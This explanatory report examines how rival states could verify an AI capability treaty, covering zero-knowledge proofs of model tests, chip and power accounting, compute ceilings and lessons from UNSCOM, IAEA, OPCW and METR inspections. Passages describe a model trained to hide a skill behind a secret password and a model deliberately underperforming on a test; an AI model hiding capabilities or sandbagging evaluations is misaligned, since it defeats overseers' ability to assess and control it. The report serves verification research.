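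Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could do the testing instead. The two states would build it together, give it full access to the model and erase its memory afterwards. Both states would have to trust its competence and honesty, and the model it was testing might be more capable than it was.

Even unlimited access to a model might not reveal everything it can do. Harack and colleagues describe a model whose developer has trained it to hide a skill until someone enters a secret password. If the training worked well enough, the model might show no trace of the skill that further training could strengthen. They aren't sure that even skilled testers with full access would find it, unless the testers had time to train other models with the developer's algorithm and check whether the tested model was suspiciously weak for its size.

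## What can a zero-knowledge proof show about an AI model?

A sealed machine protects the weights and the questions only if nobody breaks the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, state B could run the test on its own computers and prove the result to state A, which wouldn't have to trust B's machines or the chipmaker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for ordinary benchmarks, so that users wouldn't have to trust the scores a developer reports.

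In the cyber example, B would prove the following statement:

*B knows weights W that match the published hash h. When program P runs a model with these weights on test T, using random numbers r, the score is at most 60.*

P includes the instructions the model receives, its tools, its time limit and the scoring rule. If the instructions are bad, B can still produce a valid proof that the model scored 60 or less with those instructions.

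### From commitment to verdict

The test could run as follows.

1. B publishes the hash of its weights, A publishes a hash of the questions, and both agree on P.
2. Each side contributes to the random numbers, without knowing the other's contribution in advance.
3. A gives B the questions. It is now too late for B to change the weights.
4. B runs the test, records every intermediate result and computes the proof from this record.
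5. A checks the proof against both hashes and P.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. If B controlled the random numbers, it could repeat the test until the model scored low enough to pass. With a model that can solve 65% of such tasks, this would take only about six attempts on average.

A doesn't learn the weights, the model's answers or the exact score. But it normally learns roughly how the model is built, such as the number and size of its layers, because P has to describe the calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves hiding the type of architecture to later work.

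However, B learns all the questions, because a zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's data but not the checker's. B has already committed to its weights, so it can't train this model to fail this test, but A can't safely reuse the questions, and B can now repair any secret software flaws the questions contain. Methods exist for computing on encrypted questions, but they add a lot of computation to an already slow procedure. B could also produce the proof inside a sealed machine that keeps the questions hidden from it. If someone broke the hardware, the questions would leak, but B still couldn't fake the score.

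### How to check a calculation without repeating it

Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum. Many proof systems check such sums with the sumcheck protocol. Suppose B claims to know the sum of a formula's values over every combination of 30 inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. There are about a billion combinations, so A doesn't want to compute the sum itself.

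1. B sends a curve that shows how the total depends on the first input, with all combinations of the other 29 already added up. A checks that the curve's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
2. A picks a random number and looks up the curve's value there. This becomes the new total to check, with one input fewer.
3. They repeat this for the other inputs. After 30 rounds, A needs the value of the formula at only one point.

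If the first total was false, B had to send a false curve to pass the first check. Two different simple curves meet at only a few points, so the false curve almost certainly has the wrong value at A's random number. The error carries over from round to round until A finds it in the last one. The last value depends on the weights, so B has to derive it from the data it committed to at the start. In the zero-knowledge version, B also adds random numbers to hide the real values.

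In practice, B replaces A's random choices with values calculated from a hash of B's own messages. B can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later. *Sable* (Solberg 2026) puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 2<sup>−103</sup>, or one in 10<sup>31</sup>, under standard assumptions about the hash.

### What a proof costs

Proofs are slow to produce because the prover has to account for every intermediate number. They also need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues wrote in March 2026 (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) that proving a calculation typically took at least a thousand times as much work as doing it, and that full proofs for AI models still seemed infeasible.

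Proving times then fell quickly. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from several other institutions. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. The only earlier proof of the same model had taken 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), while FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

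The table combines these results with older ones from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, represents the state of the art in 2025.

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | One A100 chip |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 1.5 | Server without AI chips |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 41–44 | One RTX PRO 6000 chip |
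| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 110 | One H100 chip |

Generating a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a factor of 72 to 94 for FlashProve. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

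Sable proves a text of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, so 100 tasks of that length would take about 11 hours on one chip, which a state could easily manage. But a serious attack on a network could take a model millions of tokens, and part of the proving work grows with the square of the text's length. The proof would also have to cover the practice network that the model attacks, and neither system does this.

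Neither system fully meets the two states' needs. FlashProve hides the weights, but it works on windows of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the token that follows each window. It doesn't check random choices. Sable checks every token, the random choices and the point at which the model stops, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's weights.

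Both also replace the model with a slightly different version that uses only whole numbers. On ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely next token as the original 86% of the time. It scores 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on school mathematics, compared with 88.6%. Under a capability limit, small losses like these would help B, because the conversion might let a model just above 60 pass. To compensate, the treaty could set a slightly lower limit or require B to use the whole-number version in practice too. Song is trying to prove answers from models exactly as companies run them, but the full proof so far is for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and it took 450 seconds.

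The software can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used a proof-checking program to verify the mathematics of FlashProve, but according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match. Rival states would probably each want to write their own checking program.

A limit on loss would be easier to prove than a limit on cyber skill, because the model only has to read a text, without using tools. A would also lose less by showing B a text than by showing B a set of secret software flaws. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed value of its training objective, which for a language model is normally the loss, on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the proof would take 131 seconds on an A100, based on the sum of separate measurements of the main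 operations.

### Checking only part of the calculation

Lighter methods avoid most of the computation by checking only a random sample of the steps. A language model consists of layers of simple units, and the value of each unit depends on the values in the layer before it and on the weights between them. In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the prover commits to all these values. The checker picks a random unit in the last layer and recalculates its value from the units that feed into it. Then it picks one of those at random and does the same, until it reaches the input. It has to follow a whole path because checking one random unit would often miss a substituted model, whose values usually become inconsistent only in the later layers.

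This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and in experiments the test caught every model that behaved very differently from the promised one. But it gives up two things that matter a lot between rival states.

The method doesn't preserve secrecy, because the prover has to reveal the values along each path, and it isn't exact. Anchuri and colleagues show that it works against a prover that swaps in a substantially different model. Their several attempts to forge the values all failed, but they only conjecture that forgery is hard in general.

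B's best way to cheat would probably be a small change, such as altering a few answers. If the false steps affected 1% of the paths, a check of 100 random paths would miss them 37% of the time. Checking 500 paths would reduce this to 0.7%, but would also show A more of the model.

*TOPLOC* uses short fingerprints of the values inside the model, at 258 bytes per 32 tokens. In its experiments, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without false alarms. However, Solberg points out that the checker needs a copy of the model for comparison, which A doesn't have.

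These methods are useful when a customer wants to know whether a company is secretly substituting a cheaper model. The company gains little from each swap and would lose customers if they caught it. The methods are much less suitable for checking a state, which might spend years preparing a single forgery.

### When the answer depends on an outside judgement

All these methods assume that a program can score the test. A program can check whether a model found a password on a practice network, but other tests need an expert to judge whether an attack plan would work, or an experiment on real equipment. In October 2026, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that zero-knowledge checking is impossible in general when the result depends on an outside source such as an expert or an experiment.

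One of the paper's examples is a company that wants to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. The paper's proof simplifies this to about a million possible molecules and 20 tests, with each result as random as a coin toss. The company claims to know a molecule that passes all 20. A dishonest company could pick any molecule, pretend that it passed, and send exactly the messages an honest company would send if that molecule had passed. The checker can tell the two apart only by running at least one test on the molecule, which requires knowing which molecule it is.

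The result holds even if the checker has much more time than the original calculation took. It also covers debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Chiesa and colleagues prove only that no method works for every check involving an outside judgement, so some of these checks may still be possible. But the cyber test has the same difficulty. If A doesn't believe B's account of what the expert said, A has to ask the expert about the attack plan, which reveals the plan to A.

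Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around this. If the expert or laboratory digitally signs each answer, B can prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers and that together they meet the standard for a pass. A must trust the signer to be honest and competent, and to keep the signing key safe. The signer also sees the molecule or the attack plan, so B must trust the signer to keep it secret.

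### Which of the four requirements does a proof meet?

| Requirement in the cyber case | Does a proof meet it? |
|---|---|
| The test measures the skill | No. B can prove a score on a useless test just as well. |
| The model did its best | No, but B can prove that it followed an agreed procedure. |
| The tested model is the one in use | Partly, for the answers that B submits. |
| No stronger model exists | No. B commits only to the models it declares. |

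Proofs might help more than expected with the second requirement. B could do the further training itself instead of giving testers a copy of the model. It would train on data that A picks after the commitment, and prove that it followed the instructions. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a low-compute form of further training takes two to four minutes on an A100 for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. A thousand steps would take up to three days, which seems acceptable. But B could prepare its model to resist a procedure that it knows in advance, as it could with a sealed machine.

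To meet the third requirement, B could prove that a random sample of the model's everyday answers came from the weights it had committed to. FlashProve suits this quite well, because the commitment takes 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Constantin mentions that regulators could use it to check that a provider's chips are running approved models. But if B chooses the sample, it can leave out every answer that came from a different model, so A would still need some way to monitor what the chips produce.

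Supporters can accept all this and still want the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for the largest models. They mainly want to prove how much computation went into training, which current rules leave developers to report themselves. They argue that agreements without technical verification are merely declarations. Xia and colleagues emphasise that a proof doesn't depend on trusting a chip maker, which matters more to rival states than to companies. B could also produce the proof without letting inspectors into its data centres.

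This is a good reason to use proofs when the parties already agree on a test that a program can score. B could no longer lie about the result, and A could check it without relying on Intel, Nvidia or a jointly guarded building. But B could pass just as easily with a model that deliberately underperformed on the test, and training a model to do that would be much easier than breaking the cryptography.

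## How would the parties know that no stronger model is hidden?

State B could prove that its declared model scores 50 on the cyber test while keeping a second model, which scores 80, in a building that state A doesn't know about. State A could hardly search for the second model's weights, because a trillion weights at one byte each fit on a single storage drive.

Training such a model from scratch is much harder to hide, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Most proposals therefore rely on counting chips, much as SALT counted silos instead of the warheads inside them. A would count B's chips, find out what they had been used for, and work out whether enough were left over to train a stronger model.

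### Accounting for every chip

If an H100 chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, it does about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 90 days. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes.

To rule out a secret run of this size, the parties would need to do several things.

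1. They make an inventory of the chips that already exist and track new ones from the factory.
2. Each data centre declares what its chips did and publishes a commitment to its records.
3. Inspectors pick random pieces of the declared work and repeat them on computers they trust. For a training run, B saves the weights at regular intervals. The inspectors start from one saved copy, repeat the training steps and check that they arrive at the next copy.
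4. They compare the declared total with what the chips could have done, using signals that B doesn't control, such as network traffic and power draw.
5. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for data centres that nobody declared.

Repeating the recorded work exposes false entries in the records, but not work that B left out. Only comparing the totals can reveal that, and the comparison has to be quite accurate. A site with 10,000 chips could do about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. If the declared work and confirmed idle time account for 94% of this, the rest is enough for a secret run of almost 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

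The inventory has a similar problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the research institute MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could complete a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days.

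### Six layers, of which three are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, which they call layers, of checking how states use thousands of AI chips over several months. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states developed it fully.

| Layer | What it does | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Record what each chip runs, for confidential analysis | Some are common, but a state could probably get round them |
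| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Need new devices and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate the total work, while trusted computers repeat samples of it | Sensors exist, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Could start with little preparation |
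| Interviews with staff | Look for contradictions between accounts | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Uses spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already exists |

The three layers that are ready all depend on people making mistakes or talking, so a small, loyal team that stays off the telephone could defeat them all at once. Baker and colleagues admit that it is unclear how effective these layers are.

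The technical layers don't depend on loyalty, but they need much more work. For example, B might write training code to fool inspectors who rerun only part of a training run, and researchers still have to develop tests that would detect this. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing purpose-built verification hardware.

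### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a chip's electricity consumption limits how much it can have computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight this limit is when the operator is trying to cheat. They assume that the meter is perfect, and that inspectors have already confirmed by other means that the declared work really ran. The energy then adds up as

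total energy = (declared operations × cost of each) + (hidden operations × cost of each) + overhead

The meter shows only the total energy used. The energy per operation varies a lot, and B controls most of the factors that affect it. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, it varied by a factor of about 13 with the number format, which is roughly how many digits the chip uses for each number. It varied by almost another factor of two with the data, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. B can therefore do its declared work on data that takes little energy to process, let A assume that the data took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

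Suppose A knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each declared operation then cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden operation on 8-bit numbers can cost as little as 0.51. If the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, the energy B can save pays for hidden work equal to

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

times the chip's capacity. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. The result can be more than 1 because the chip is rated to do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the 58% of its time that remains is just enough.

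This is a worst case in which everything favours the cheat. When Kimpson and colleagues built a cheating schedule, it still hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run. The limit gets much tighter if A knows or assumes more. Each row below adds to the ones above it.

| What A knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter can't exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
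| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work needs, from repeating it | 34% |
| The hidden work resembles one of two realistic AI calculations | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, never cold | 5.9% |

Inspectors can't yet do better than the first row against a hostile state. Repeating the work helps only if they know the speed and voltage at which B's chip ran, and they have no reliable way to observe these. An antenna next to the machine might pick up the speed, but Kimpson and colleagues leave this to future work. Without both values, the figure stays at around 100%. The third row depends on guessing what a cheat would run. A weaker assumption, that B would train a leading model with 16-bit numbers, reduces the first figure only from 116% to 66%.

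The measurements also come from individual A100s and use the chip's own energy counter instead of an outside meter. A real data centre has thousands of chips that share cooling and power supplies, and Kimpson and colleagues don't give a figure for a whole data centre. If the most favourable result, 5.9%, applied to a site with 100,000 chips, B could still hide the work of 5,900 chips.

### A ceiling on training

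The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban every training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

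On the assumptions above, 16 chips would pass 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 18 days but take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. To reach the higher figure, a secret project would therefore have to run for years or use a larger site, which inspectors might find.

The ceiling is low enough that the treaty would forbid anyone to train DeepSeek-R1 again, since Scher and colleagues estimate that it took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two other proposals, which would reserve training above 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, respectively, for a joint international laboratory. An American executive order, since revoked, only required developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

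Even a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations misses some of the best models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic now recommends regulating from 10<sup>25</sup>. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the statement covers "most" models, so the strongest may well have taken more. McCandlish's statement doesn't show that anyone can build a leading model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but outsiders can't say how many more it takes, since developers usually keep these figures secret.

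Training compute has also become harder to define. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use compute to generate training data with other models and to teach models to reason, and the rules often leave this out. A treaty would have to specify whether a developer who uses one model to write training data for another must count the compute for both.

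A more basic gap is that even perfect monitoring of new training runs would miss a secret cyber model that B trained before the treaty. B wouldn't need a large site to use the model either, since the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could just about run one with a trillion one-byte weights. Scher and colleagues say that controlling the use of dangerous models would need more invasive measures. They want development to stop before anyone trains such a model, but the cyber agreement may already be too late to prevent that.

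### Less compute for the same skill

A ceiling on compute also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly later models matched an earlier model's performance, and finds a factor of 16 to 60.

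If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a given capability needs 1/36 (1/6 × 1/6) as much compute after two years. The table applies each estimate to a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today.

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after two years | H100 chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 890 |
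| 16 times | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 130 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 9 |

In the sixfold case, B could hide the run in a building that draws a little over one megawatt, as many ordinary factories do. In the last row, B wouldn't have to hide anything, because nine chips are fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

The last row is probably too pessimistic. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Such models are easy to improve on. Still, a secret project would also be catching up, so the right figure for a treaty may be higher than the usual estimates of progress at the frontier.

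Small sites may also benefit less than the table suggests. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations four times as efficient but a run of 10<sup>20</sup> only 10% more efficient. A treaty that limited compute would probably also slow the search for better methods, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker account for this effect in their forecasts in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025).

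The parties could lower the ceiling each year to compensate. But at a sixfold annual gain, a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> would have to fall in about two and a half years to 10<sup>22</sup>, the level at which monitoring begins in the draft. The allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would have to shrink to one chip in about a year and a half, or two and a half years at a threefold gain. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

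They therefore want to restrict the research itself. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview these people and encourage whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. This might slow progress considerably, but compliance would be hard to verify. A new training method can fit on a few pages, and one good idea can be worth years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The estimate of how many people to watch also assumes that people do the research, but AI systems now do some of it. Although these systems need chips, they can't be relied on to report violations.

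The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would instead make all AI research public. The parties would then not have to police ideas or fear a rival's secret method. But a hidden project would also get every improvement without doing the research. Publication is therefore safe only while inspectors monitor every group of chips large enough to use the published methods, and the forum user who reacted to Anthropic's figures doubted that they would cover every such group for long.

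### What the records would give away

Detailed records of how a company uses its computing are also useful intelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such records for AI companies that want to show they are slowing down. For each job, the company would record who ran it, when, on which chips and for how long. It would also keep the code and data for research jobs, and the model, the amount of text and often the conversation itself for customer jobs.

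Records like these could show a rival which experiments a laboratory repeats at a larger scale, and so which ones worked. If an intelligence agency used the same data centre, a sudden rise in its translation jobs from one language might show where it expected a crisis. Even the totals would show how much computing a state could divert to its armed forces.

Dean and Larsen would publish only the share of computing that goes to each broad purpose, and an outside auditor would check the detailed records. In their example, 64% goes to research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serving customers. They think their basic method is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to show that a company had cut its research from 64% to 20% of its computing, but not accurate enough for the draft treaty, because 6% of the computing at a site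 with 10,000 chips is almost twice the maximum the treaty allows for a training run.

Companies are cautious even with auditors they have invited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. A rival state would be less willing to accept conclusions without the evidence.

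For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues suggest leaving small projects alone and analysing the data from taps and sensors confidentially, on computers that both sides have secured. These devices would need careful vetting, since a tap between chips could pick up parts of the model. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty and consider them worth accepting to avoid a race to superintelligence.

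Exempting small projects protects most secrets only while the ceiling is high. As the parties lower it to keep up with better methods, inspectors have to look at more hospitals, universities and weapons laboratories. B could ask to keep its military data centres closed, but A would suspect that the hidden model was in one of them. The two sides might agree to let each use a small number of chips in complete secrecy. On the assumptions above, about 80 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, so the allowance would have to be well below 80 chips, which is far too few for a modern army.

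## Who could see the evidence and report only the verdict?

If state B won't let state A into its military data centres, the two could send in an outside assessor, who would see B's records and models, keep the details secret and tell A only whether B was keeping the agreement. Unlike a sealed machine with a fixed program, a human assessor could follow up a suspicion. But A has to believe that the assessor is competent and doesn't favour B, and B has to believe that nothing the assessor learns will reach A. Iraq stopped believing this about United Nations inspectors in the 1990s, with good reason.

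### Inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its longer-range missiles and its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to inspect everything except the nuclear programme, which it left to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying them. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane with an American pilot.

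Iraq did cheat at first, hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years. Coe and Vaynman credit the discovery to luck, because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The Special Security Organisation, which also protected Saddam, did much of the hiding. To learn how Iraq moved documents and equipment, inspectors had to study this organisation's compounds, officers and radio traffic, and the same knowledge would help anyone planning a coup.

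In June 1996, Iraqi security services broke up a plot that the CIA had backed. Scott Ritter, an American who led many UNSCOM inspections, later said that CIA officers had served that month on a team that tried to enter bases of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the president.

UNSCOM also eavesdropped on Iraqi security units itself and relied on American, British and Israeli intelligence to make sense of the recordings. In 1998 the United States took over the operation with its own equipment, and Ritter complained that UNSCOM no longer received much of what the operation collected. In early 1999, the *Washington Post* reported another operation, which UNSCOM's leaders had not known about. American technicians had built a radio network for UNSCOM's remote cameras and secretly put antennas in it that picked up Iraqi military communications. American officials acknowledged helping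 UNSCOM to eavesdrop but denied using it to overthrow the regime.

In December 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The military analyst William Arkin counted 100 targets. About half were palaces, guard units and secret police, and only 13 were connected to banned weapons. Arkin thought the planners had used what American officials learned through UNSCOM.

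Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to spy, not because it had weapons to hide. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Fear of spying probably wasn't Iraq's only motive, since Saddam Hussein told his American interrogators that he had also wanted Iran to think Iraq might still have such weapons.

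The obstruction looked like guilt to outsiders. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had hidden things so well before that the lack of direct evidence didn't reassure them.

Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of cheating the more often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse an inspection 90% of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 90%. But if an innocent state has other secrets at the same site and would refuse 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

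In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission that employed and paid its own inspectors. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but promised them nothing in return. Iraq let the inspectors in from November 2002, probably more because of the threat of invasion than because of the new rules. They found no stockpiles in about four months. The commission was more independent than UNSCOM, but the United States, one of the governments it served, invaded without waiting for its verdict.

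### Inspectors who see only part of a site

Other inspectorates have avoided a breakdown like this, mostly by limiting what their own inspectors can see.

A centrifuge plant enriches uranium in long rows of spinning cylinders called cascades. The IAEA has to check that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make uranium for bombs. The operator and most governments want to keep the centrifuge design secret, because anyone who can copy it can produce bomb material. Pakistan's enrichment programme started from designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s.

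In 1983, a group of states with enrichment technology agreed with the IAEA on "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors may ask to enter the cascade hall at times the operator can't predict, typically four to twelve times a year, and the operator must let them in within two hours. That gives the operator time to cover sensitive parts, but not to undo changes to the pipes. The inspectors follow an agreed route, look for changes and don't need to see inside a centrifuge. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths, because a few particles of uranium can reveal how far the plant has enriched it.

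States can also ask the IAEA to read especially sensitive design documents on their own premises, so that no copy goes to its headquarters in Vienna. States and the agency can still disagree about what inspectors may see. In 2004, Brazil hid its centrifuges at Resende behind panels, citing trade secrets. After months of negotiation, the IAEA agreed to view the pipes and valves without seeing the centrifuges.

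The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) restricts its instruments as well as its inspectors. To identify a chemical, inspectors break its molecules into fragments and compare the pattern of fragments with a library of known chemicals. A complete library would also reveal a factory's secret ingredients. The OPCW's software therefore has a "blinded" mode, which searches only for chemicals relevant to the treaty and displays only the matches. This is easier than hiding a warhead's design behind an information barrier, because the list of banned chemicals is public.

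In a challenge inspection, the host can cover equipment, log off computers and have the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so inspectors have used these rules only in exercises.

Limits on access don't protect an inspectorate from its own member states. In 2002 the United States, the OPCW's largest funder, pushed through the dismissal of its director-general, José Bustani. Bustani said he was dismissed for trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in their car for breaking into its wireless network. That week, the OPCW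 had confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that had poisoned a former Russian spy in England.

Some secrets can't be shown to any inspector, however loyal or well guarded. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the IAEA to monitor plutonium from dismantled warheads while it was still in secret shapes. The IAEA employs people from many countries without nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States and Russia to help such countries obtain them. The partners therefore put an information barrier between the inspectors and the detector, so that inspectors would learn only whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. The detector that Russian scientists demonstrated at Sarov in 2009 grew out of this work. The partners declared their task complete in 2002, but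 neither country ever placed any plutonium under such inspection.

With pipes, listed chemicals and a minimum mass of plutonium, the parties could define in advance what the inspector should look for. AI assessors usually have to decide for themselves which evidence matters and what it means.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The non-profit evaluator METR tried this in 2026 to find out how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of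 its models.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased models, but that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR's conclusions therefore depended on the company's records and on what company staff told it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The team wasn't unanimous about this conclusion. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

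METR had looked at much more than these scores, but readers couldn't see most of the key evidence because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

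This arrangement is considerably better than silent redaction because readers know where the gaps are, although they can't fill them. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another honest assessor might have reached a different verdict from the same material. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

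### How much a verdict can hide

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but many readers would have imagined a much lower number.

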